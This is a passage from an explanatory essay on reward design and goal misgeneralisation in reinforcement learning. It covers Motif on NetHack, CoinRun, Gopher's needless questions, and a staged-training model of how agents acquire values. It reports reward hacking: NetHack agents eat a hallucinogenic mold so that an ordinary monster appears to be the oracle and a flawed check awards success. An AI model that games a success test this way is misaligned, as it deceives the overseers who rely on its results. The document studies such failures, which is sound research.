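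Suppose the survey robot earns 0.1 points of novelty per step in an enormous building, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Exploring forever is worth 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10 points. Its designers also give it 20 points for returning to its dock, which ends the survey. A robot beside the dock goes in, because 20 is more than 10. But if the way back is a familiar corridor with no novelty, discounting reduces the 20 points to less than 10 once the dock is more than 69 steps away. The robot would return from a short trip but not from a long one, and a test in a small building wouldn't reveal the problem.

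Dharna and colleagues describe a real agent that got stuck because its bonus didn't run out. A programmer trained it to play Pokémon Red with a reward for unfamiliar screens. It left the first building quickly, then stopped in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. When he raised the threshold for what counted as new, it explored the rest of the map.

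*Goal Hijacking* suggests making the bonus run out. It also suggests maximising the task reward while keeping the agent's behaviour within a set distance of that of a trusted agent trained without the bonus. This constraint makes sense only if the trusted agent can already do something useful, but designers often add a bonus because an agent trained on the task reward alone learns nothing.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a related mistake, in which the reward gives a little credit to something that is useful only as a means. In its example, an agent moves between a neutral state, a costly one with a true reward of −1, and a valuable one with a true reward of M. The costly state is a stepping stone to the valuable one. The best policy keeps moving, but it spends most of its time in the neutral state, because the agent leaves that state at a low rate, ε. The agent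 ends up staying in the costly state forever if

credit for the means > credit for the neutral state + ε × credit for the end

With ε = 0.01, M = 10 and the other two credited correctly, any credit above 0.1 for the means is enough. The agent then loses 1 point per step, while the best policy gains about 0.09. A designer could make this mistake by giving a survey robot a few points for having a full battery, and the robot would then stay on its charger.

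### Added rewards that change nothing

Some added rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies reward shaping, which means adding rewards as hints to help an agent learn faster. Badly designed hints had caused problems. Klassen quotes researchers who rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards its goal but didn't punish it for heading away, and it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

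The safe kind of hint starts with a potential, Φ, which gives every state a number. The designer can choose these numbers freely. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then:

added reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding a reward of this form does not change which policies are optimal. Without discounting, this is because any added reward the agent gets by moving to a state with higher potential is lost when it moves back. The added rewards over a circular trip therefore sum to zero, so the bicycle gains nothing by riding in circles.

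With discounting, the proof compares the values of actions. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The added reward changes it to:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The correction depends on the state but not on the action, so every action in a given state loses the same amount and the best one stays the best. The same identity holds for policies that aren't optimal, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal too.

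*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, unless the designer can assume more about the environment, any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the original reward may make a different policy optimal. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on every update as giving the agent different initial estimates of Q, which experience can correct.

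The theorem does not cover an ordinary safety penalty. Designers could make a breakdown penalty of 10 fit the theorem by giving the state "broken down" a potential of −10. The robot would then lose 10 points when it broke down. But without discounting, the theorem requires the potential to be zero once the episode is over, so the robot would get the 10 points back at the end of the trip. Room B would still score 3 and room A 1. Designers add a safety penalty to change which policy is best, so a penalty that met the theorem's conditions would be useful only as a hint.

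Novelty bonuses fall outside it for a similar reason. A robot that visits four new rooms in a loop and returns to where it started keeps 4 points, whereas a potential-based reward would add up to zero over the loop. The bonus also shrinks with repeated visits, so it isn't a fixed function of where the robot is. Designers could try to fix this by including the list of visited rooms in the state. The potential would then be the number of rooms seen, which rises by one with each new room. But the potential still has to return to zero at the end, so the robot would lose all its points when the survey finished.

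Combining a reward for exploring with one for safety or speed therefore creates a new problem, whose best policy may differ from the best policy for either reward alone. The theorem doesn't help find the best policy for the combined reward, so researchers have to train an agent and see how it behaves.

### A language model's preferences as a reward

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) did this with the language-model bonus mentioned earlier. Their agents played NetHack, a game in which the player descends through a dungeon full of monsters. The layout changes every game, and death is permanent.

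The researchers first trained ordinary agents to maximise their score in NetHack, and saved what these agents saw at different stages of training. The game displays a short message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers showed Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, half a million pairs of messages from the saved screens and asked which message in each pair was more likely to mean progress. The model could also choose neither.

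They then trained a smaller network to give each message a number, r, that fitted the answers:

probability of preferring a to b = e^r(a) ÷ (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If message a scores 1 point higher than message b, for instance, the predicted chance that the model prefers it is 73%. This gave the agents their bonus:

bonus = r(message) ÷ N(message)³

Messages in the lower half of the ranking earned no bonus. For the rest, the bonus was divided by the cube of N, the number of times the message had appeared in the current game. A second appearance therefore earned an eighth as much as the first, and the total from repeating a message could never exceed about 1.2 times the first bonus. Without this division, agents got stuck in loops, trying to pick up weapons and armour that their available actions didn't let them use.

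Agents trained on this bonus alone achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both scored higher still. The combination worked best when the two weights were similar. Increasing the weight on the score eventually brought the agents down to the level of those trained on the score alone.

The three kinds of agent also played differently. Those trained on the score rushed downstairs, where new levels and gold earned points, and met monsters they weren't strong enough to fight. Those trained on the bonus killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both also learned to fight, but then took more risks. They went deeper and collected more gold, but died sooner.

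Nobody had written a reward for staying alive, so the security objective that protected the agent had come from the bonus for progress. It is hard to tell how much the language model's preferences contributed. The bonus was mostly positive, which can be enough to make an agent stay alive, as in Burda and colleagues' games.

The preferences did affect how agents treated the player's pet, an animal that accompanies the character from the start. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the player could have scored for. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for those trained on the bonus, though the second figure varied widely between training runs. The language model ranked messages about hurting the pet among the worst. When the researchers prompted it to prefer agents that engage in combat, the new reward encouraged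 attacking the pet, among other things.

It is less surprising that agents trained with the bonus outscored those trained on the score, because the bonus was never independent of the score. The language model's prompt included an instruction to prefer agents that maximise the score, along with hints about killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. The messages also came from agents trained on the score. A prompt without these hints still worked well, but less well. The bonus therefore seems to reflect what the language model had read about NetHack more than curiosity.

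### The hallucinated oracle

Klissarov and colleagues then gave the agents the harder task of finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. An agent earned 50 points for getting next to the oracle and nothing otherwise. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human players.

The researchers also described this experiment in a post, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (2023). Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the oracle and learned nothing. Agents trained only on Motif's bonus played sensibly but never found it either. Agents trained on the sum of the two succeeded about 30% of the time.

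But these agents almost never left the first level. They waited, often for thousands of turns, until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. They killed and ate it. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, so the agent went up to another monster and stayed beside it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the oracle. The program that checked for success used the monster's appearance, so it awarded the points.

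Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". An agent behaves as intended when it optimises either of two rewards alone, but misbehaves when it optimises both. Their explanation is that the bonus gave the agent new abilities, such as surviving long enough to meet the right monster, which it could then use to exploit the task reward.

The definition fits this case imperfectly, because an agent trained on the task reward alone didn't behave well. It did nothing useful, so it never had the chance to misbehave. The test for success was already flawed before anyone added a bonus. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story with a success rate of 40%, treat it as a familiar kind of reward hacking by a more competent agent.

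The bonus also did not crowd out the task, whereas it does in *Goal Hijacking*. The researchers gave the task reward a weight of 10 and the bonus a weight of 0.1, so a single success counted for 500 points before any further scaling. The agent pursued what earned the most reward, and the second objective changed which ways of earning the task reward it was able to discover.

It remains unclear how the program detected the oracle. In a reply to *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a reader calculated that a 30% chance of seeing the oracle would require about 137 turns next to a monster, which a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive. The reader wondered whether the program checked only for the oracle's symbol, an @, which about 80 kinds of monster share. That would make the trick much easier, but standing next to an ordinary shopkeeper a level or two down should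 then also work.

### Changing the prompt and closing the loophole

The behaviour depended on how the researchers worded the language model's prompt. They wrote another prompt with nearly the same meaning, which called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for a summary instead of an analysis, and told the model to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained with this version didn't use the hallucination trick and learned to go down through the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

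The loophole was still open, but these agents learned a different way to succeed. A small change in wording had changed the preferences, which changed the bonus and therefore what the agents practised. When the task was to get a high score, the same rewording made no significant difference. The researchers suggest this is because there are many ways to get a high score, whereas the oracle task defines success very narrowly. They tested only one alternative wording on the oracle task, so the result shows that the behaviour can disappear, but not how often it would.

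The researchers also fixed the task itself with a variant called "oracle-sober", in which finding the oracle counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards could still solve it, though less often than before, so the combination of rewards could produce the intended behaviour once the test for success was right. The success rate alone had looked like a breakthrough, but the fix was easy because the researchers had watched the agents play.

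Later researchers have rerun Motif, but to test other things. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked on Motif, used its official code with newer language models. In the 2023 work, the largest model had led agents to the oracle much more consistently than smaller ones. With Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as one with 70 billion. Zheng and colleagues kept the original oracle task for completeness, but noted that agents can solve it by reward hacking. A success on that task could still be a hallucination, so their success rates don't show whether the trick recurred.

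They also developed a system that gets judgements from the language model while the agent is still learning, so it doesn't need a collection of messages from agents trained on the score. This removes one of the ways the score had influenced Motif's bonus, but their default prompt still told the language model to favour a high score. The system's best version matched Motif on every task except the oracle, where it still did well.

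In September 2026, *What Is Worth Representing?* reported a different failure. It used Motif to train agents that set their own goals, but the language model that compared their actions had no access to those goals. In one example, the model treated the task as going somewhere and rated the agent lower for picking up an object. If the agent's goal was to pick up a grey key, the reward penalized the right action.

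## Why good training results do not settle which goal was learned

Klissarov and colleagues discovered the hallucination trick by watching their agents play. Watching can reveal misbehavior during training, but it can't distinguish agents whose different goals lead to different behavior only after training. This is a case of underdetermination, where the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well.

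### Three goals with the same score

Suppose the designers train the survey robot in buildings that all have ten small, safe rooms along a short corridor. Each time the robot enters a new room, it earns a point, checks one more place for dangers and covers new floor using very little battery. The robot will therefore enter all ten rooms whether its goal is to find new rooms, check for dangers or cover floor using little battery.

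The designers then send the robot into a larger building. It has been through most of it, and three places remain:

- The archive is 60 metres away. The robot has never been inside, but it can see through the glass door that the room is tiny and harmless.
- The boiler room is 30 metres away. The robot surveyed it an hour ago, and a gas alarm has gone off there since.
- The hall is 5 metres away. The robot has been inside but has left most of the floor uncovered.

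| Learned goal | Points per training building | First choice in the larger building | Points for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find new rooms | 10 | Archive | 1 |
| Check for dangers | 10 | Boiler room | 0 |
| Cover ground cheaply | 10 | Hall | 0 |

Training in more buildings of the original kind wouldn't tell the designers which robot they have. By Bayes' rule, the scores should change their opinion like this:

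odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the scores under goal A ÷ probability of the scores under goal B)

If both goals lead to ten points in every building, the fraction is 1, whether the robot has trained in one building or a million. Something other than the reward, such as the design of the robot's network, the training algorithm or the random numbers it started from, has to tip it towards one goal. Researchers call such tendencies inductive biases. The designers could add training buildings where the two goals earn different scores, but they would first have to think of how the goals differ.

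### A proof about ambiguous training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe, and in doing so prove a general result about goals.

They start with a training objective U, another objective Ũ, and a set S of training conditions. For the survey robot, each condition would be one kind of building. A policy is optimal for an objective if no other policy has a higher expected score on it. They then define three terms:

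- **Goal-environment ambiguity:** in every condition in S, U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies.
- **Substantial divergence:** in at least one possible condition, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** the agent acts optimally for U in all the training conditions, but in new conditions it acts optimally for some other objective and does very badly on U.

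Their first lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent that acts optimally for U throughout S. If the training conditions are ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralises.

The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for Ũ everywhere. In the training conditions, whatever is optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U, so this agent gets a perfect score and the method may produce it. But substantial divergence means that in some condition outside training, everything optimal for Ũ is very bad for U. The agent does badly there even though it has lost none of its skill.

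The proof requires less than the definition of ambiguity, under which two goals must have the same set of optimal policies in training. The survey robot's reward ignores distance, so a robot that zigzags between the ten rooms also scores 10. Zigzagging isn't optimal for the goal of covering ground with as little travel as possible, so the training buildings aren't strictly ambiguous between the two goals. But every route that is optimal for that goal still scores 10, and the proof relies only on that. The same problem can therefore arise with more pairs of goals than the definition covers.

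Friedl and colleagues assume that, for all the developers know, the training method could produce any capable agent. Real training algorithms have inductive biases, and if a developer could show that these favour the intended goal, the lemma would not apply. The lemma therefore shows that a perfect training score can't prove which goal an agent has learned, but it doesn't estimate how often the wrong one will emerge. It also assumes that agents are perfectly optimal, which real agents aren't.

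Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the reward is incomplete, because the system could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, the reward is wrong because it favours copying the engineer, and every fully capable system will do so.

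An open-ended goal could easily have the same problem. If people reward a system for its discoveries, it might learn to make discoveries or to find whatever its judges consider a discovery. If the judges assess all the discoveries in training correctly, the training results won't show which goal the system learned.

### A coin at the end of the level

The first experiments on goal misgeneralisation came several years before the proof. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right.

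The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agents had learned to go right.

Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more of them reduced it further. An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some, so the researchers also calculated how often agents would hit an invisible coin. Even agents trained without any moved coins hit the visible coin slightly more often than that, which suggests that it had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that agents hit visible and invisible coins almost equally often. In their version, placing the coin anywhere in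 the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make agents collect coins anywhere.

A little variety in training doesn't always help much. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

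In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the line blocked the way. Training did not show whether colour or shape mattered, so going for the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines. Someone who asks for exploration may have no such preference, in which case neither choice would be a mistake.

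The intended and learned goals don't have to match perfectly in training either. In a third game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

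Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn proxy goals like these because they are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may depend on simpler features, as "go right" seems to, or the agent may have more chances to act on it. For instance, an agent encounters keys earlier and more often than opened chests.

### Shields, trees and a bad guide

Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition than Langosco and colleagues, who require only that an agent act in a goal-directed way while earning little reward. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. An agent counts as capable if a small adjustment, such as a different prompt or a little extra training, would let it do the task well. They call this test provisional. Without a condition like this, an agent that had lost the ability to see coins could count as having the wrong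 goal.

One example involves a security objective that protects the agent itself. An agent moves around a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it collides with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, which destroys the monster. Shields earn no points themselves. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

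The researchers trained some agents on 25-step games, where monsters were nearly always present, and tested them on 200-step games. These agents kept gathering shields after destroying the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had often seen a grid without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

The short-game agents collected fewer shields once the monsters were gone, but still more than the other agents did. They had received evidence in training that shields earned no points. Always preferring shields didn't match the reward perfectly, but it scored well enough in short games for training to leave that preference in place.

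An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. In another of the games, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping served both the goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no points for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Exploration similarly uses up the places left to explore. A survey robot trained on nearby, safe rooms will eventually finish them and have only distant and dangerous ones left.

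The agent that followed a partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order had learned to follow instead of exploring. In training its partner was an expert, so following spared it from working out the order by trial and error. With a bad partner, it was meant to notice the first penalty and start exploring. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information to do this, but it scored far below an agent that moved at random.

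Unlike most of the other examples, this one came from an agent built for a different purpose. The agent was also trained to predict where its partner was, which may have made following the partner easier to learn, but it never earned a reward for following.

### Asking what 6 is

The example closest to open-ended goals comes from a language model. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten sample dialogues about arithmetic. In each, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for the value of each unknown in turn and then gives the answer.

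The researchers then tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns, with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. It generally handled one and three unknowns correctly, even though every example it had been given had two. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied 6, answered 8.

According to the prompt, the computer gives the answer once it knows all the values. But the ten samples also fitted the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about these results, uses the case to show that the problem isn't limited to reinforcement learning, since the model learned the task only from samples in its prompt, without any reward.

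Asking for information helped with the arithmetic in every sample, and Gopher kept asking when there was nothing left to find out. It seems to have learned something more flexible than the samples' format without learning what the questions were for. Copying the format exactly would have meant asking two questions every time, but Gopher matched its questions to the number of unknowns except when that number was zero. Gopher dates from 2021, so the result doesn't show how often current models ask needless questions.

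Researchers can't always tell whether a failure belongs in this category. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which an informative answer was always a good one. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too, in which case the model learned to do what they rewarded.

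Shah and colleagues also point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation. The examples show that it can happen in quite different systems but give little information about how likely it is.

### More than one goal at a time

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found that their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, rather than the single learned goal assumed in each explanation so far. They used a simple environment in which they could specify some goals, but not others, through an explicit input to the agent. They often couldn't explain why an agent chose one goal over another.

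They tentatively suggest implicit goal conditioning, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, like unintended instructions. For example, a survey robot might check for dangers in buildings with concrete floors but cover ground using few resources in carpeted ones, perhaps because of an accident of its training.

This would make the larger building in the table less informative than it appears. If the robot goes to the hall, its designers learn that it covers ground efficiently in that building, but a change of flooring might send it to the boiler room. A robot with a fixed trade-off between the goals might give up on the archive as the corridor got longer, but new flooring wouldn't affect its choice. To distinguish these possibilities, the designers would have to change details that seem irrelevant, and there are very many such details.

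### Whether the agent has a goal at all

A sceptic might object that the goal exists only in the observer's description. The CoinRun agent is a network that turns images into movements, and one could describe what it learned as a habit of moving right. Shah and colleagues apply their terms so widely that they say even an image classifier can be interpreted as having a goal of detecting snow. Its training pictures of wolves all contained snow, and it then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. Most people would just say that it had picked up a misleading pattern. If calling this a goal adds nothing to that explanation, goal misgeneralisation is an ordinary error, and the term only makes it sound more alarming.

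Claims about an agent's goal can be tested because they imply predictions that can turn out wrong. In CoinRun, the agents' behaviour fitted both "go right" and "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by letting agents pass through the wall. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

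They also propose a general test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable the path would be if the agent were following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of about 99.99% that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old position were goal-directed. It gave about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they joined a memorised route. The researchers wrote the rules that generated these paths instead of training agents, so the result supports the definition but doesn't show how trained agents behave. The calculation also quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

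A simpler check is to score agents on the suspected proxy goal as well as the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this to make sure that low scores on the intended goal come from a wrong goal and not from incompetence, since an agent that had become incompetent would do badly on both. In its version of the game with keys and chests, the test levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

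These checks justify talking about goals as a way to predict behaviour, but they don't show that the agent contains anything like a single goal. CoinRun provides some evidence that it doesn't. The agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Yet the part that chose actions took the agent straight through the wall. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* discusses misaligned goals that a network represents internally. Claiming that an agent has such goals is a stronger claim, and would need evidence from inside the network.

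But underdetermination doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out, because it also affects systems whose goals anyone can read. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights by watching a customer called Alice. Its goal consists of three numbers, which are the weights it gives to cost, stops and night flights:

score = (cost weight × cost) + (stop weight × number of stops) + (night weight, if the flight is at night)

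Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. The assistant watches her choose twice, and both times the only non-stop option is a night flight. In one case, the non-stop flight costs 7 units, and the alternatives are a night flight with one stop for 4 and a daytime flight with one stop for 8. These flights score −10, −12 and −13 under her weights, so she takes the non-stop one.

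An assistant with weights of 1, −5 and 2 would score them 9, 1 and 3 and make the same choice. It would also agree with her the second time, so it could end up with these weights after a perfect training record. But these weights favor spending more money, while her efficiency objective was to spend less. Given two non-stop flights, one in the daytime for 3 units and one at night for 9, the assistant would book the night flight.

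## How earlier training shapes a goal learned later

When several goals would each produce perfect performance in training, something other than that performance has to favour one of them. What the agent learned earlier is an obvious candidate. A language model first learns to predict text, then to answer as an assistant, and often then to solve problems that a program can check. A designer who adds a reward for exploring after these stages is adding it to a system that already has preferences.

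Brown and Young built a small version of this problem, in which they could change the pipeline and keep everything else the same.

### Two goals in a maze

Each maze is an eight-by-eight grid with randomly placed walls. The agent sees it as an image and can move up, down, left or right. In the simplest training, the maze contains one object, such as a red cross, which is the goal. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. The episode also ends after 200 steps, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses 20 points.

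This step penalty is an efficiency objective, but Brown and Young used the same one in every stage. Their results therefore concern which objects an agent goes for, and can't show what happens when training for efficiency comes before training for something else.

The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which makes 12 objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on a second goal, which could be any red or black object. That produced 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents had training that included a distractor, an object worth nothing, bringing the total to 298.

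To test each agent, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs from a list of 24 objects, which included green objects and two new shapes that had never been goals.

Like Langosco and colleagues' choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of these tests had no right answer, and an agent could have wandered or chosen differently every time. To test whether the choices fit a single ranking, Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, with higher-scoring objects expected to be chosen more often. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs.

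Scores can only do this well if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C usually prefers A to C. The agents had fairly consistent preferences about objects they had never encountered, though the reward did not require this.

### What survived the second stage

Some features influenced the agents' preferences more than others, even after a single stage of training. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses attracted the agents most, and black attracted them least, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. These agents used a convolutional network, a type of image-processing network that tends to classify things by shape, so a different design might have produced a different ranking.

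Early values also persisted. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. After the second stage, it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although it had received no reward for either in 3 million steps. Across the two-stage pipelines, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents whose first goal lacked them. Agents whose goals had included a wider range of features also pursued more kinds of object.

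The second-stage mazes in these pipelines contained no blue objects or diamonds, so a preference for them didn't reduce the agent's reward, and there was no training pressure to remove it.

Third, an existing value can stop a new one from forming. Brown and Young trained an agent to reach a red cross after it had learned to reach a red object of another shape. Its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Going for red already led it to the goal, so it had little left to learn from the shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned that a light comes before food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

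Blocking makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents were often much less likely to value the cross shape if it came in the second goal rather than the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared nothing.

In the learning curves, an agent's reward usually fell when the goal changed and then quickly recovered. In some pipelines it didn't fall, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. Such a smooth transition may mean that the agent has learned very little about the new goal, though a designer would probably welcome it.

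### Simulating how values form

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its pipeline alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million adjustable numbers with an imaginary learner that has ten, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. It takes this learner through the same goals in the same order.

The learner gives each object a value, v:

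v = φ · S w

Here φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the object has, and w holds the learner's ten numbers. S is the saliency matrix, which sets how fast each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects another. If S is the identity matrix, all features count equally and learning about one doesn't affect the others, so an object's value is the number for its colour plus the number for its shape.

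Values determine choices. In a maze with only the goal object, the chance that the learner reaches it is:

p = e^v ÷ (1 + e^v)

The 1 stands for ending the episode without reaching anything, which has a value of 0. With two objects in the maze, the chance of reaching each one is proportional to e raised to its value.

To simulate a stage of training, the method adjusts w in small steps that increase this score:

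score = p + τ × h(p)

Here h is the entropy of p, which is largest when p is one half, and τ is a positive constant. The first term pushes the learner towards the goal, and the second keeps it from becoming completely certain. The slope of the score is proportional to 1 − τv, so the learner stops when the goal's value v reaches the target 1/τ. Without a distractor, each step changes w only in the direction Sᵀφ, which depends on the goal's own features.

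These two facts give a formula for where a stage ends if it runs to completion:

w after = w before + ((1/τ − v before) ÷ ‖Sᵀφ‖²) × Sᵀφ

When the goal's current value falls short of its target, the learner divides the shortfall among the goal's features. Geometrically, this is a projection, because the learner moves to the nearest w at which the goal has its target value. The next stage starts from there. The shortest move changes other values only where it must, so early values persist. If a familiar feature already gives the goal some value, the shortfall is smaller and a new feature gets less.

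Suppose S is the identity matrix, all ten numbers start at zero and τ is 0.25, so the target is 4, the value at which the learner reaches the goal 98% of the time. The first goal is a red cross. Its value is 0, so the shortfall is 4, and red and cross get 2 each. The second goal is a black cross, which already has a value of 2 because of its shape. Black and cross each get half of the remaining 2 points, which raises black to 1 and cross to 3.

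| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the learner from the top row is offered a red ring and a black ring, only the colours count, because it was never trained on rings. The red ring is worth 2 and the black ring 1, so when the learner goes for either of them, it chooses the red one e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 73% of the time, even though black was trained last. A learner trained on the black cross alone would choose the red ring only 12% of the time. Both learners give the black cross a value of 4, so they do equally well in the training mazes.

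If the second goal had been a black ring instead, it would have shared no features with the red cross, and all four features would have ended at 2 in either order.

In the real analysis, Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value so that the predictions matched the agents' choices. The fitted matrix reproduces the features' unequal influence on those choices. If all values started at zero, training on a red cross would put about two thirds of the value on the shape, and training on a red diamond would put slightly more than half on the colour. With these figures, the agent in the worked example would end up valuing black only about a sixth as much as red.

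The method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. With near-ties again excluded, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of test pairs. A version given only the last stage reached 77.3%, so an agent's earlier training clearly matters. A version given both stages without their order reached 87.1%, so order added little. Order mattered somewhat more in a harder test, where Brown and Young fitted the method to one-stage agents and predicted two-stage ones. The prediction error was 0.185 for the full method, 0.202 without order and 0.264 with only the last stage.

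These results all come from one type of network, trained with one algorithm in mazes, in at most two stages. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so chance could account for part of the difference between any two agents, though the averages over many pipelines are more reliable. The method also assumes that an object's value is a sum over its features, which may not hold for goals with a more complex structure.

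### Hazards first, exploration second

Reaching a red cross is also a closed goal, which is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to exploration. A red cross stays red however often the agent reaches it, but a room stops being new once the agent has been inside, and the formula doesn't account for features that disappear in this way.

It can still suggest what to look for. Suppose the designers first train the survey robot to inspect possible hazards in familiar rooms, until the feature "possible hazard" has a value of 4. They then reward it for entering new rooms, but every new room in their training buildings happens to contain a possible hazard. That feature already gives the goal its full value, so the shortfall is zero and the feature "new" gains no value. The robot collects the whole exploration reward without having learned to explore. It has no reason to enter a new, harmless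 room, such as the costume store.

If the new rooms in the second stage are harmless, the two features don't overlap. "New" gets a value of 4, "possible hazard" keeps the value it already had, and a new room that might contain a hazard is worth 8. This robot does learn the goal of exploring, but the old goal competes with it whenever the robot has to choose between an unexplored room and a familiar boiler. When the two features do overlap, the security objective (which might protect the robot or the people in the building) has replaced the purpose of exploring.

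Brown and Young didn't run this experiment. The result is a prediction from a very simple formula, and a real network might not represent danger and novelty as separate features. Researchers could test the prediction quite cheaply by training agents on hazards and then on new rooms, varying how much the two overlap, and then testing the agents in buildings where danger and novelty don't coincide.

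### Insecure code and bad advice

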